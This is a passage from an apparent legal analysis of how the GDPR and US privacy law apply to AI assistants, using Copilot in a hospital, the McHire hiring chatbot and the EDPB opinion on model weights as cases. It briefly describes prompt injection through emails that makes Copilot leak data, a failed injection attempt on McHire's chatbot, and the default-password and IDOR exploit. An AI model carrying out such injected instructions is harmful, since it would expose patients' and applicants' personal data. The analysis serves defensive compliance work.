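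Microsoft chooses Copilot's initial settings, but the duty in Article 25 falls on the hospital. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, reports that administrators can now stop Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted emails. This setting would have been relevant to EchoLeak. It was still in preview in August 2026, and Microsoft leaves it off by default.

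A hospital might have a good reason not to turn the setting on. Family doctors send referrals by email, and summarising them may be one of the main things staff want from Copilot. The hospital could instead limit Copilot's access to internal data, so that an injected instruction would expose less. Leaving both the setting and the permissions unchanged would be harder to defend.

Under Article 28, the hospital may use only a processor that offers sufficient guarantees about its security. The two must have a contract that limits the processor to the hospital's documented instructions and binds the processor's staff to confidentiality. The contract must also give the hospital some control over subcontractors and a right to audit, and it must require the processor to help with breaches and impact assessments and to delete or return the data when the service ends. These terms are compulsory for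 personal data, and a trade-secret owner would be wise to ask for many of them too.

Under these terms, a hospital that had set a policy excluding confidential emails had in effect given Microsoft an instruction, and because of the label fault, Microsoft's software did not carry it out. Under Article 82, people can claim compensation from a processor that acted against the controller's lawful instructions or broke its own duties under the regulation. A patient who suffered damage could therefore have a claim against Microsoft as well as the hospital, and the hospital could try to recover Microsoft's share of any compensation it paid.

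The contract does not transfer the hospital's duties to Microsoft. A regulator would still examine whether the hospital had chosen the right settings and watched for notices of faults. The hospital could hardly blame Microsoft for over-sharing, since its own staff set the permissions.

### What counts as appropriate security

Article 32 applies to both the hospital and Microsoft. They must weigh the cost, the state of the art, the nature of the processing, and how likely and how severe any harm to the people concerned would be. After a large breach in Bulgaria, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how judges should apply this test.

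In July 2019, the media revealed that attackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The breach affected more than six million people. One of them, identified in the judgment as VB, sought 1,000 leva (about €510) in damages because she feared that someone would misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The agency produced documents to show that it had taken the necessary precautions, and argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was deficient. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the questions of principle to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

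In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the CJEU held that a breach does not by itself prove that a controller's security was inadequate. The court reasoned that the GDPR requires measures to prevent breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", and is meant to reduce the risk rather than eliminate it. The regulation also lets controllers show that their measures were appropriate, which would be meaningless if every successful attack proved they were not. Posner reasoned similarly in *Rockwell*.

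But the judges placed the burden of proof on the controller, so the agency had to show that its measures were appropriate. VB did not have to prove what the agency had done wrong, which would have been very difficult from outside. A national court must then look at what the measures were, how the agency applied them and what effect they had in practice, not only at what the agency intended. An expert's report may help, but the court need not always order one and must not simply adopt its conclusion.

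*Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU's press release, summarises two further rulings that favour victims. A controller is not excused merely because criminals carried out the attack. To be excused, it must prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage. A person's fear that others may misuse her data can also count as damage for which she may claim. The following month, in MediaMarktSaturn, the CJEU held that shop staff's mistake in giving a customer's papers to the wrong person did not by itself prove inadequate security either, so the same approach covers the hospital's internal errors.

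The judges described the assessment in two stages. The hospital would first identify the possible breaches, with their likelihood and their consequences for patients and staff. For health data, the consequences can be serious even when a single colleague reads the file. The likelihood depends partly on volume. If 4,000 staff each ask Copilot five questions a day and only one answer in 100,000 contains a record that the person asking should not see, the hospital would still have one such disclosure every five working days. (The rate is invented for the example, and a hospital would need to test its own system to estimate it.)

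The second stage is to compare the hospital's measures with those risks. Over-sharing would be the hardest failure to defend. Microsoft had warned of it, the hospital controlled the permissions, and correcting the worst of them takes staff time but no new technology. Permissions that were adequate when employees searched for files by hand may also be inadequate once an assistant searches for them. Article 24 requires controllers to review and update their measures where necessary, so the hospital could not defend its permissions on the ground that they had not changed.

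The hospital would have a much better defence to an EchoLeak attack in early 2025. The flaw was not public and only Microsoft could repair it, so the hospital could not reasonably have fixed it. The hospital would need to show that it had limited what Copilot could retrieve, because it could control that part of the risk. The same defence would be weaker by December 2026. A hospital could still say that it did not know the attacker's particular route, but after EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak it could not say that the general danger was unknown.

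A court considering the label fault might look at whether the hospital had tested its policy. A tester could have found the fault in a few minutes by putting a fictitious confidential email in Sent Items and asking Copilot to summarise it. But a tester who tried only the inbox would have found nothing wrong, and a court might well accept that test as reasonable. Once Microsoft had published its notice, the hospital would have to explain why it had kept Copilot Chat running for staff who handled the most sensitive correspondence.

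C-340/21 therefore leaves a deployer that relies mainly on the model in a weak position. The hospital would have to prove that its protection was appropriate, using evidence about its own deployment, such as the permissions it had removed and the results of its tests. An instruction in the system prompt or the provider's general assurances would not be enough.

### When the 72 hours begin

Article 33 requires a controller to report a personal data breach to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The controller need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 4 defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access, so a flaw that nobody has exploited is not a breach.

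The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If Microsoft tells the hospital at 9 a.m. on Tuesday that an attacker has taken patients' letters, the hospital has until 9 a.m. on Friday to report it. The hospital may send the details in stages if it does not yet have them all, and must give reasons if it reports late. As the processor in this arrangement, Microsoft must tell the hospital without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach, but the 72-hour limit does not apply to it.

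| Event | Is it a breach? | Must the hospital report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft announces that it has repaired a flaw and found no sign of an attack | No, unless the hospital finds evidence of one | No |
| An injected email sends patients' letters to an outsider | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot summarises a doctor's own confidential email for that doctor | Probably not, if nobody else sees the summary | Probably not |
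| Copilot shows a clerk a colleague's sickness record from a folder open to all staff | Yes, if the clerk had no proper reason to see it | Yes, unless a risk to the colleague is unlikely |

A setting made by mistake does not mean that the hospital authorised the clerk to read the record, even though the software let her open the folder. The hospital could take into account that she reported it at once and is bound to secrecy, which may make harm unlikely. It must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it decides not to report. If a breach is likely to cause a high risk, the hospital must generally also tell the affected people under Article 34.

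These rules can leave a hospital unaware of a flaw for a long time. Microsoft knew about EchoLeak from January 2025, but its customers learned of it only in June. If Microsoft had no sign of an attack, it had no breach to report under Article 33. Waiting to announce a flaw until a fix is ready is reasonable, because an announcement would also alert attackers. But a hospital has to plan for periods when its assistant has a serious flaw that the hospital doesn't know about, and limiting what the assistant can access is one of the few precautions that works then.

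The hospital also needs logs of which documents Copilot retrieved for which employee. Without them, it may be unable to tell whose data leaked. It would then struggle to give the regulator the approximate number of people and records involved, which Article 33 asks for where possible. The logs contain personal data themselves, so the hospital has to restrict access to them too.

### What the impact assessment must cover

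Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for individuals, particularly if it uses new technology. The article mentions large-scale processing of health data, so a hospital that let Copilot search patients' letters would almost certainly need one. In its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, the ICO tells organisations that the great majority of AI uses involving personal data will need an assessment under the equivalent British duty.

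Article 35 sets the minimum content. For this hospital, the assessment would have to include:

- a description of the processing and its purposes, covering which mailboxes and sites Copilot searches, who uses it, and what data goes to Microsoft and any subcontractors;
- an explanation of why the processing is necessary and proportionate, including whether staff could do the same work with access to fewer files;
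- the risks to patients and staff, such as over-sharing, injected emails, failures of labels and inaccurate summaries;
- the measures that address each of those risks, with evidence that they work.

The hospital must take advice from its data protection officer and, where appropriate, ask the people affected for their views. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes. Copilot changes often (Microsoft extended label-based blocking in April 2026, for example), so an assessment made at the time of purchase would soon be out of date.

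A hospital can take its method from *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations – Large Language Models*, a report that Isabel Barberá wrote for the EDPB in 2025. Barberá follows personal data through each stage of a language-model system, from what the user types to what the model outputs. At each stage, the organisation estimates how likely and how severe the possible harms are, chooses measures, and then assesses the risk that remains. She works through several examples, including a customer-service chatbot. The EDPB commissioned the report from an outside expert, so it does not have the authority of the board's formal guidelines. Still, a hospital that ignored the privacy risks of language models altogether would have difficulty claiming that it had assessed its risks carefully.

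The CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, is more specific about choosing a system. In its July 2024 guidance on deploying generative AI, it advises organisations to start from a concrete need and to define which uses they permit and which they forbid. It also suggests favouring local, secure and specialised systems. A general assistant that searches a whole organisation's mail is nearly the opposite of such a system. The hospital could follow the advice by giving ward staff an assistant that searches only clinical guidelines and reserving Copilot for administrators whose accounts have no access to patients' records.

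That would sacrifice some of the benefit. A consultant preparing for a clinic may find a summary of a patient's correspondence more useful than anything in a library of guidelines. The hospital could provide this with a separate tool that retrieves one patient's file at a time, after checking that the consultant is treating that patient. A letter containing injected instructions could still distort the summary, but it could not make the tool fetch another patient's file.

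None of the regulators' guidance, including the ICO's advice on layered defences, prohibits an assistant like Copilot. But if the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite the measures, Article 36 requires the hospital to consult its regulator before it starts. A hospital that connected Copilot to all its patients' letters would find it hard to avoid consulting the regulator, because it cannot eliminate prompt injection and a single successful attack could expose very sensitive data. If it deployed Copilot more narrowly, it could more credibly conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable.

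### Italy's annulled fine on OpenAI

European regulators have taken few enforcement actions that show how they would apply these duties to a language model. In December 2024, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) calls this the first generative-AI fine under the GDPR. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026.

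The case began on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned the service from processing Italians' data. According to Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the breach under Article 33. It also alleged that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had informed people poorly, had no system to check users' ages, and had not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. In addition to the fine, OpenAI was to pay for a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

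A security failure prompted the investigation, but the list of violations did not include inadequate security under Article 32. The Garante punished OpenAI partly for not reporting the leak. Even if the court had upheld the decision, a hospital would have learned more from it about reporting leaks promptly than about how well it must protect an assistant.

The court decided only whether the Garante had the power to act. When a company processes data across several EU countries, the GDPR normally gives the leading role to the regulator in the country of its main establishment. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each country's regulator could investigate it. On 15 February 2024, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in Dublin as its European establishment. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier but did not issue its decision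 until 2 November.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before February 2024, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. Judge Damiana Colla rejected the distinction. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that pending proceedings should move to the new lead regulator if there was no final decision yet. The EDPB wrote that such questions arose "mainly" in cases of continuing violations, which she took to mean that completed ones could raise them too. As PPC Land explains, the court also thought the Garante's approach would force judges to examine the merits of a case just to work out which regulator was responsible for it.

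She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The law firm ADVANT Nctm nevertheless argues, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), that the result was in practice a defeat for the authority on the merits. That fairly describes what happened to the fine, but the judgment did not clear OpenAI, and the Irish regulator could in principle take up the same allegations. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has temporarily replaced its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), on its website with a notice about the judgment.

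A hospital could not expect to benefit from the argument that worked for OpenAI. If it treats patients in one country, its national regulator will usually be responsible for it, wherever Microsoft has its European headquarters. That regulator could ask the hospital for its impact assessment and records without waiting for Irish proceedings against Microsoft.

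## The McDonald's hiring chatbot and American privacy law

In the United States, a company that exposes personal data may face legal action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as well as under state laws and special rules for finance and health care. Each protects different data and offers different remedies. A 2025 incident at McHire, the website McDonald's restaurants use to recruit staff, helps to compare them. A chatbot had collected the data, but people could get it without tricking the chatbot.

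### A guessed password and a missing permission check

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a hiring site where applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. Olivia asks for their contact details and the shifts they can work, then gives them a personality test. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry looked into the site after reading complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. They describe what they found in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on ian.sh.

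They first applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia. The injection failed, apparently because the chatbot could only choose from prepared replies. They then noticed a small link for Paradox.ai staff on the restaurant owners' login page. They entered 123456 as both the username and the password, which logged them in as administrators of a test restaurant.

That account should have shown them only test data. But when they opened an application they had submitted themselves, they saw that their browser requested it from the server by number, about 64,185,742. They asked for a lower number and received a real applicant's details, because the server did not check whether their account was allowed to see them. Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The server returned applicants' names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses and answers.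 It also returned a token, a string of characters that could be used to log in to the site as the applicant.

Carroll and Curry reported the flaws on the evening of 30 June 2025. The password stopped working in under two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had resolved both problems.

Olivia withstood the one attack that two outsiders tried on it, but the records were exposed anyway. The experiments described earlier favour access control over a model's refusals, but access control helps only if it is in place and works on every route to the data. Paradox.ai had commissioned penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, but none found the flaw. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the company had also passed two well-known security audits in 2019. A deployer that relies on a vendor's certificates could therefore miss a flaw like this one, which the outsiders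 found in a few hours.

### Records within reach and records viewed

Carroll and Curry wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. The figure matches the number on their own test application, so it seems to count records rather than people. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai replied that these were chat records, and that most were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. If the numbering started at one and had no gaps, fewer than about 32 million records contained personal data. Someone who applied to several restaurants may have more than one such record. Paradox.ai gave no exact count.

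Far fewer records are known to have been viewed. The researchers downloaded seven to confirm the flaw, and five of those contained a candidate's name, email address, phone number and IP address. Paradox.ai said that no Social Security numbers were exposed and that nobody else had seen any candidate's information.

Paradox.ai's evidence for the last claim is incomplete. The company said its records showed that no other outsider had used the test account, which nobody had logged into since 2019. But according to Carroll and Curry, anyone with a McHire account and access to a restaurant's inbox could have exploited the missing check. That presumably includes a restaurant manager with a legitimate password. To rule this out, Paradox.ai would have had to search its logs for accounts that requested other restaurants' records. It may have done so, but it did not mention such a search in its statement.

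Krebs on Security also questioned the company's description of the incident as isolated. In June 2025, malware on the personal device of a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam stole hundreds of passwords, many of them slight variations on one another. The developer had once used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required stronger login checks since 2020. But the stolen data included the developer's credentials for the company's central login system. A regulator could use this to argue that the password 123456 was part of a pattern, though it does not show that anyone took more applicants' data.

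### Whether weak security is an unfair practice

To treat poor security as an unfair practice, the FTC must meet the test described earlier, whose main element is actual or likely substantial injury to consumers. By June 2024 it had brought 47 cases over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices, according to DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024). Most such cases end in settlements, so judges have said fairly little about what the test requires.

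The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained it in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Wyndham licensed its hotel brand to about 90 independently owned hotels and managed the computer systems that held their guests' details. Hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card information from more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that one hotel's system used "micros", the name of the software's maker, as both the username and the password.

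Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required. Judge Thomas Ambro held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant, and that the statute calls for a cost-benefit analysis. This analysis weighs the probability and expected size of the harm to consumers at a given level of security against what consumers would pay for stronger security. He accepted that some cases would be close. But the FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at all at critical points and no encryption for some customer files, not just weak firewalls or weak encryption. The FTC had also warned in a 2007 guidebook that hackers try default passwords first. The court let the case continue without deciding whether Wyndham had broken the law.

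Costs weigh against Paradox.ai in this analysis, because closing an account that nobody had used for six years would have cost almost nothing and checking permissions on each request is routine programming. *Wyndham* also suggests that the FTC could look beyond the vendor, because in that case it sued the company that owned the brand over systems at independently owned hotels. McDonald's had less direct control than Wyndham, since Paradox.ai ran McHire. But Adam Pilton, a security adviser quoted in Communications of the ACM, said a client and its vendor are typically both responsible for checking default passwords, and that failures often occur when each assumes the other will do it.

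The injury would be harder to prove. Wyndham's guests lost money, while the only people known to have seen applicants' details at McHire were researchers who reported the flaw. The FTC can act when injury is only likely, so it could argue that a fraudster might have posed as a McDonald's recruiter and asked applicants for bank details. Paradox.ai would answer that this did not happen in the years the account was open.

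The FTC made a similar argument about exposed data in its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which made a file on 9,300 patients available to strangers for about ten months. The file included Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes. A security company downloaded it, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to get a copy. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that substantial injury was likely. The agency's commissioners overruled him, reasoning that the disclosure was itself a harm to privacy and that exposing such a file was likely to cause injury.

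In 2018, the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* threw out the resulting order without deciding whether the commissioners were right about injury. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that negligent security could be unfair. They objected to the remedy because an order has to identify the conduct that the company must stop, and this one instead required LabMD to run a security programme that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. If the FTC later complained that LabMD had left out a particular measure, each side would call an expert, the experts would disagree, and the judge could not tell from the order which one was right.

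*LabMD* therefore limits what the FTC can order more than what it can call unfair. That would be a minor obstacle in a case like McHire, where the faults are easy to name. An order could forbid default passwords and require the server to check a user's permissions before returning any applicant's record.

The FTC still brings such cases. The National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026) reports that the FTC gave final approval to an order against Illuminate Education on 5 June 2026. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, an intruder used a former employee's login to copy the data of more than 10.1 million students, including health-related information, and remained undetected for about 13 days. The FTC accused the company of unfair security practices and of misrepresenting both its security and how promptly it would report breaches. The proposed order included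 no financial penalty, according to Mondaq. Illuminate had no chatbot, but the former employee's login resembles the forgotten account at McHire. Injury was much easier to allege against Illuminate because the intruder took the students' data.

### Promises about confidentiality

If the FTC accuses a company of deception instead, it has to prove only that a statement likely to matter to customers was misleading, not that the security was unreasonable. Wyndham mentioned encryption and firewalls in its privacy policy, and the FTC alleged that the company did not use them as described.

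In January 2024, the FTC applied this principle to companies that host AI models for other businesses, such as the provider of a shop's customer-service chatbot. It warned them to keep their promises about customers' data wherever they made them, including in advertisements and online marketplaces. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. A provider that trained its models on data it had promised not to use might have to delete both the data and the models. The agency added that a provider might also be competing unfairly if it took a business customer's competitively significant information for itself.

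That last warning applies to trade secrets as much as to privacy. If the manufacturer in the earlier examples relied on a provider's promise not to train on its discount formula, and the provider broke that promise, the FTC could act against the provider. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so the manufacturer would need its own claim for breach of contract or misappropriation. The warning comes from a post by FTC staff that explains existing law and does not create a new rule.

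The statement deals mainly with providers that use data for their own purposes, so it has limited relevance to a careless leak like McHire's. Ordinary deception law still applies to such a leak. If Paradox.ai had told applicants that only the restaurant could see their answers, the missing permission check would have made that claim false for every record it exposed, whether or not anyone looked at them.

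### California's right to sue

California lets individuals sue over some breaches without proving that they lost money. Under section 1798.150 of its Civil Code, in the version current in January 2026 on FindLaw, a consumer has to show three things:

- the breach involved certain kinds of personal information that the business had not encrypted or redacted;
- someone obtained it through "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure"; and
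- this happened because the business failed to maintain reasonable security.

A job applicant can qualify, because the Act treats any California resident as a consumer. A successful claimant gets the greater of the actual loss and statutory damages, which the Act originally set at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident. An inflation adjustment raised that range to $107 to $799 in January 2025, according to *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025), and the next adjustment is due in January 2027. To choose an amount within the range, the court considers how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and what the defendant can afford.

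Before claiming the fixed sum, the consumer must give the business 30 days' notice. If the business cures the violation in that time and confirms it in writing, the consumer can no longer claim the fixed sum. But better security installed after a breach does not count as a cure for that breach, so Paradox.ai's quick repair would not by itself have defeated a claim.

The five candidates whose details the researchers saw would probably not meet the first condition. The list of protected data in section 1798.81.5, as published in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), covers a person's name together with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number, a bank account number with its access code, or medical information. A name with an email address and a phone number is not enough. The list also covers an email address with a password, or with a security question and answer, that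 would open an online account. It does not mention tokens like the one the server returned, though an applicant could reasonably argue that the token served the same purpose as a password, since it let its holder log in as her.

If the records had qualified, counting every reachable record rather than only the viewed ones would have greatly increased the fixed damages. Five Californians could receive at most $3,995 in total, while one million would be owed at least $107 million. The statute requires more than weak security, but in 2020 a federal judge let a claim proceed in *Stasi v. Inmediata*, where, according to Baker Donelson, the plaintiffs' data had been accessible over the internet but not stolen. The ruling did not award damages.

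California also regulates contracts between deployers and their vendors. Under section 1798.81.5, a business that shares personal information with an outside company not already subject to the state's security duty must contractually require that company to maintain reasonable security. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, some businesses have also had to carry out cybersecurity audits and risk assessments since January 2026.

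### New York's rule for financial companies

New York has a much more detailed security rule, Part 500, for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. The rule would not apply to McDonald's, but it would apply to a New York insurer that recruited through a chatbot with the same faults. The insurer must review access rights at least once a year and disable accounts it no longer needs, which should have caught an account last used in 2019. Since November 2025, it has also generally had to require a second proof of identity from anyone who logs in to its systems, so the guessed password alone should not have been enough. It must also commission penetration tests every year and set security standards for its vendors.

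These requirements leave less room for dispute than a reasonableness test. An examiner at the New York Department of Financial Services, which enforces the rule, can ask for the date of the last access review. The insurer's senior managers must certify each year that the company complied or state where it did not, so a neglected account could lead to a false certification. The insurer must also report certain serious incidents, including some at vendors, to the department within 72 hours.

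On 16 October 2024, the department sent companies a letter about the risks of AI, explaining how existing requirements apply without adding new ones. Much of the letter is about criminals who use AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice. The department also warns that AI products often hold large amounts of private data, and tells companies to know which of their systems rely on AI and what data those systems keep. It suggests that companies using AI products consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private information. Such monitoring fits the kind of extraction that researchers have carried out on models, but it would not have helped with McHire, where the important requests went to the server and not to the chatbot.

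### If the chatbot had collected patients' details

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on medical privacy, covers health care providers, insurers and the vendors that handle patient data for them. It does not cover a hospital's records about its own job applicants, even if those records mention an illness, because the hospital holds them as an employer. Suppose instead that a hospital used a chatbot like Olivia to ask patients about their symptoms before an appointment, with the same password and missing check.

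HIPAA's Security Rule requires the hospital and the vendor to analyse the risks to electronic patient data and reduce them to a reasonable level. They must verify the identity of anyone seeking access, give each user a separate identity, record activity in their systems, and limit access to authorised people and programs. The shared password and the unchecked requests would be hard to reconcile with these duties. The hospital also needs a contract that binds the vendor to protect the data. As with New York's rule, regulators can act before anyone has taken a record, but patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself.

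The Security Rule labels some measures "addressable", which means that an organisation may use an alternative, or in some cases nothing, if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to remove most of that flexibility. The proposal would require encryption and a second proof of identity with few exceptions, a scan for weaknesses every six months, and a penetration test every year. The department's published target for a final version was May 2026. Organisations would have about 240 days after publication to comply, so even if the final rule came out on schedule, a hospital would still only have to meet the existing rule in early December 2026.

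The number of patients counted as affected would depend on which law applied. Under HIPAA's separate rule on notifying patients, improper access counts as a breach unless the hospital shows a low probability that the data were compromised. One factor is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data, so a hospital with good logs might be able to notify only the patients whose records somebody opened.

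California's medical-confidentiality statute is stricter, and patients can sue under it for $1,000 each over a negligent release without proving any harm. In May 2026, the state's supreme court decided *J.M. v. Illuminate Education*, a student's suit over the same breach that the FTC had pursued. According to Maatman, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *California Supreme Court Rules That A Smash-And-Grab Hardware Theft, With No Access*, the court held that confidentiality is lost once information is exposed to a significant risk of unauthorised access or use, even if no unauthorised person has viewed it. Judges should consider the form, duration and extent of the exposure and what the company did to limit it. The law firm Horvitz & Levy notes that the decision disapproved three earlier lower-court rulings.

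A hospital with McHire's faults could therefore face claims from many patients whose records nobody had opened. McHire's password was trivial to guess and the account had been open for years. Those facts would count against the hospital, but a repair within about a day would count in its favour. The student in *J.M.* lost anyway, because Illuminate helped schools track pupils' progress and was not a health care provider under the statute. A vendor whose chatbot passed patients' symptoms to their doctors would find that defence harder to use.

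### If the chatbot itself had disclosed the record

In a hypothetical version of McHire, the password is strong and the server checks every request from a human user, but Olivia can search all the applications. An applicant in Sacramento, who has not lied or guessed a password, asks who else wants the evening shift, and Olivia gives her another applicant's name, phone number and answers.

The Sacramento woman's innocence matters less here than it would in a trade-secret case, because the applicant whose details came out only has to accuse the company. The company would have little claim against the woman. Someone who guesses a password and downloads strangers' records is a much more obvious target for the federal anti-hacking law.

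The FTC's unfairness case would be stronger on injury, since a stranger has now received the data, although one phone number is still a small harm. Under the cost analysis from *Wyndham*, the main question would be why Olivia could search other people's applications. A hiring chatbot needs only the job listings and the current applicant's record. Limiting it to those would cost little and sacrifice almost nothing, so a company that had relied on the model not to disclose other records would struggle to defend that choice. The company could also no longer call the weakness unknown, because warnings about prompt injection have been published, though mostly by bodies other than the FTC. An order could forbid the company to give the chatbot any record that its user is not allowed to see, which is specific enough to avoid the problem in *LabMD*.

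An assistant that restaurant managers used to compare candidates would be a closer case, because it would have to read many applications to be useful. The company could still limit each manager's access to candidates for his own restaurant. If the company had done that, kept logs and tested the assistant, a rare disclosure would look more like the residual risk that a cost-benefit test allows.

A deception claim would depend on the wording of the promise. The promise "Only the restaurant will see your answers" would become false the first time the chatbot disclosed an answer to anyone else. Wyndham had promised "commercially reasonable efforts", and a company that made a similar promise could argue that its chatbot's mistake did not break it.

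In California, the changed fact raises the question of whether a business can be liable under section 1798.150 when its own software discloses the data. Some earlier federal decisions limited the section to breaches caused by inadequate security, as the law firm Parker Poe (2025) notes. More recent ones have read it more broadly. The strongest is *Allison v. PHH Mortgage*, decided on 27 March 2026 and described in Szewczyk's *District Court's Ruling Could Signal New Wave Of CCPA Litigation* (2026). The plaintiffs said that tracking tools on a lender's website had sent their information to other companies. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, finding that the section covers intentional and negligent unauthorised disclosures, whether by an outsider or by the business's own agents.

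For an applicant suing over Olivia's answer, *Allison* is the most useful of the 2026 decisions and orders discussed here, though none of them is about a chatbot. When a chatbot gives a stranger's details to whoever asks, that is an unauthorised disclosure in the ordinary sense, perhaps more plainly than when a website owner installs a tracker on purpose. But *Allison* is a trial judge's decision at an early stage of the case, and other judges do not have to follow it.

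The applicant would also still need to show that the exposed data was of a type on the statute's list. Dinzeo (2026), in *CCPA private right of action may be broader than expected*, reports that defendants in the tracking cases may now focus on this requirement. A name and phone number would not qualify, and would not have in the real incident. However, people tell chatbots things that no application form asks for. If the other applicant had explained that she could not work on Tuesdays because of her dialysis, Olivia's answer might have combined her name with medical information, which is on the list. A company that lets people type freely into a chatbot may therefore hold protected data it did not plan to collect.

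She would then have to prove that the disclosure resulted from a failure to maintain reasonable security. To rule on that, a court would have to decide whether training a model to withhold records is reasonable protection when software could have kept those records from the model. If Olivia had made similar disclosures about 2,000 Californians, the fixed damages would total between $214,000 and about $1.6 million, enough to make a class action worth bringing.

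An examiner could ask the New York insurer whether it had considered the department's suggestion about monitoring queries. For the hospital, HIPAA's Privacy Rule would become as important as the Security Rule, because the Privacy Rule does not permit disclosing one patient's symptoms to another. The hospital could not easily excuse the disclosure by pointing to a secure login, since the patient who asked had logged in properly.

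The company would also find it harder to work out whom to notify if a chatbot had disclosed the data. At McHire, the server's logs could in principle show which numbered records each account had requested. A chatbot discloses details in conversation, sometimes paraphrased or without a surname. To identify the people affected, the company would have to keep those conversations, or at least a log of every record the software retrieved for each one.

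## The European opinion on personal data inside model weights

A chatbot that looks up applicants' records can log every record it uses. If the company had fine-tuned the chatbot on those records instead, there would be no retrievals to log, but the applicants' details could still be in the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. European regulators therefore have to decide whether weights can themselves be personal data. If they can, the company must secure the weights under Article 32 as it would the records, and applicants may be able to have their details erased from the weights. Otherwise, the GDPR covers only what goes into the model and what comes out.

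National regulators had no common answer, so in September 2024 Ireland's regulator referred the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), to which they all belong. The board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so regulators must judge each model separately. Some models are clearly not anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, or one built to answer questions about the people in its training data. Information about people may also remain "absorbed" in the parameters of models that were not designed to provide it.

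Such a model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface, and that somebody could obtain the data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. A regulator must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

This is a strict test, because both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on letters about 20,000 patients, and an attacker could extract the details of two of them. The average risk is only one in 10,000, but the model would fail the test because of those two patients. The regulator must also consider people who get hold of the weights themselves, including through an accidental release, and an output filter gives no protection against them.

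The EDPB lists objective factors for judging which means people are reasonably likely to use:

- the training data, the model and the training procedure, including how unusual and precise the records are;
- the context of release, such as limits on who may use the model;
- other information that would help someone identify a person;
- the cost and time needed to get that information; and
- the technology available now and how it is developing.

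A model that only employees can use may therefore need less testing than one open to the public.

The EDPB says regulators should then examine how the company built and tested the model, including why it chose its sources, what it removed before training, and whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data (data with names replaced by codes). They should also check for training methods that limit memorisation, measures that restrict outputs, and audits showing that engineers followed the design. Test results matter too, but a model that resists well-known attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

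The company should be able to produce its impact assessment, or its reasons for not making one, and any advice from its data protection officer. Regulators should also look for a record of the protective measures for each data source, an analysis of how the model would resist extraction, and reports of who tested it, when, how and with what results. The documentation should include whatever the company told deployers about the remaining risks. If a regulator cannot confirm from these documents that the measures worked, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

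### What a deployer must do if the model fails

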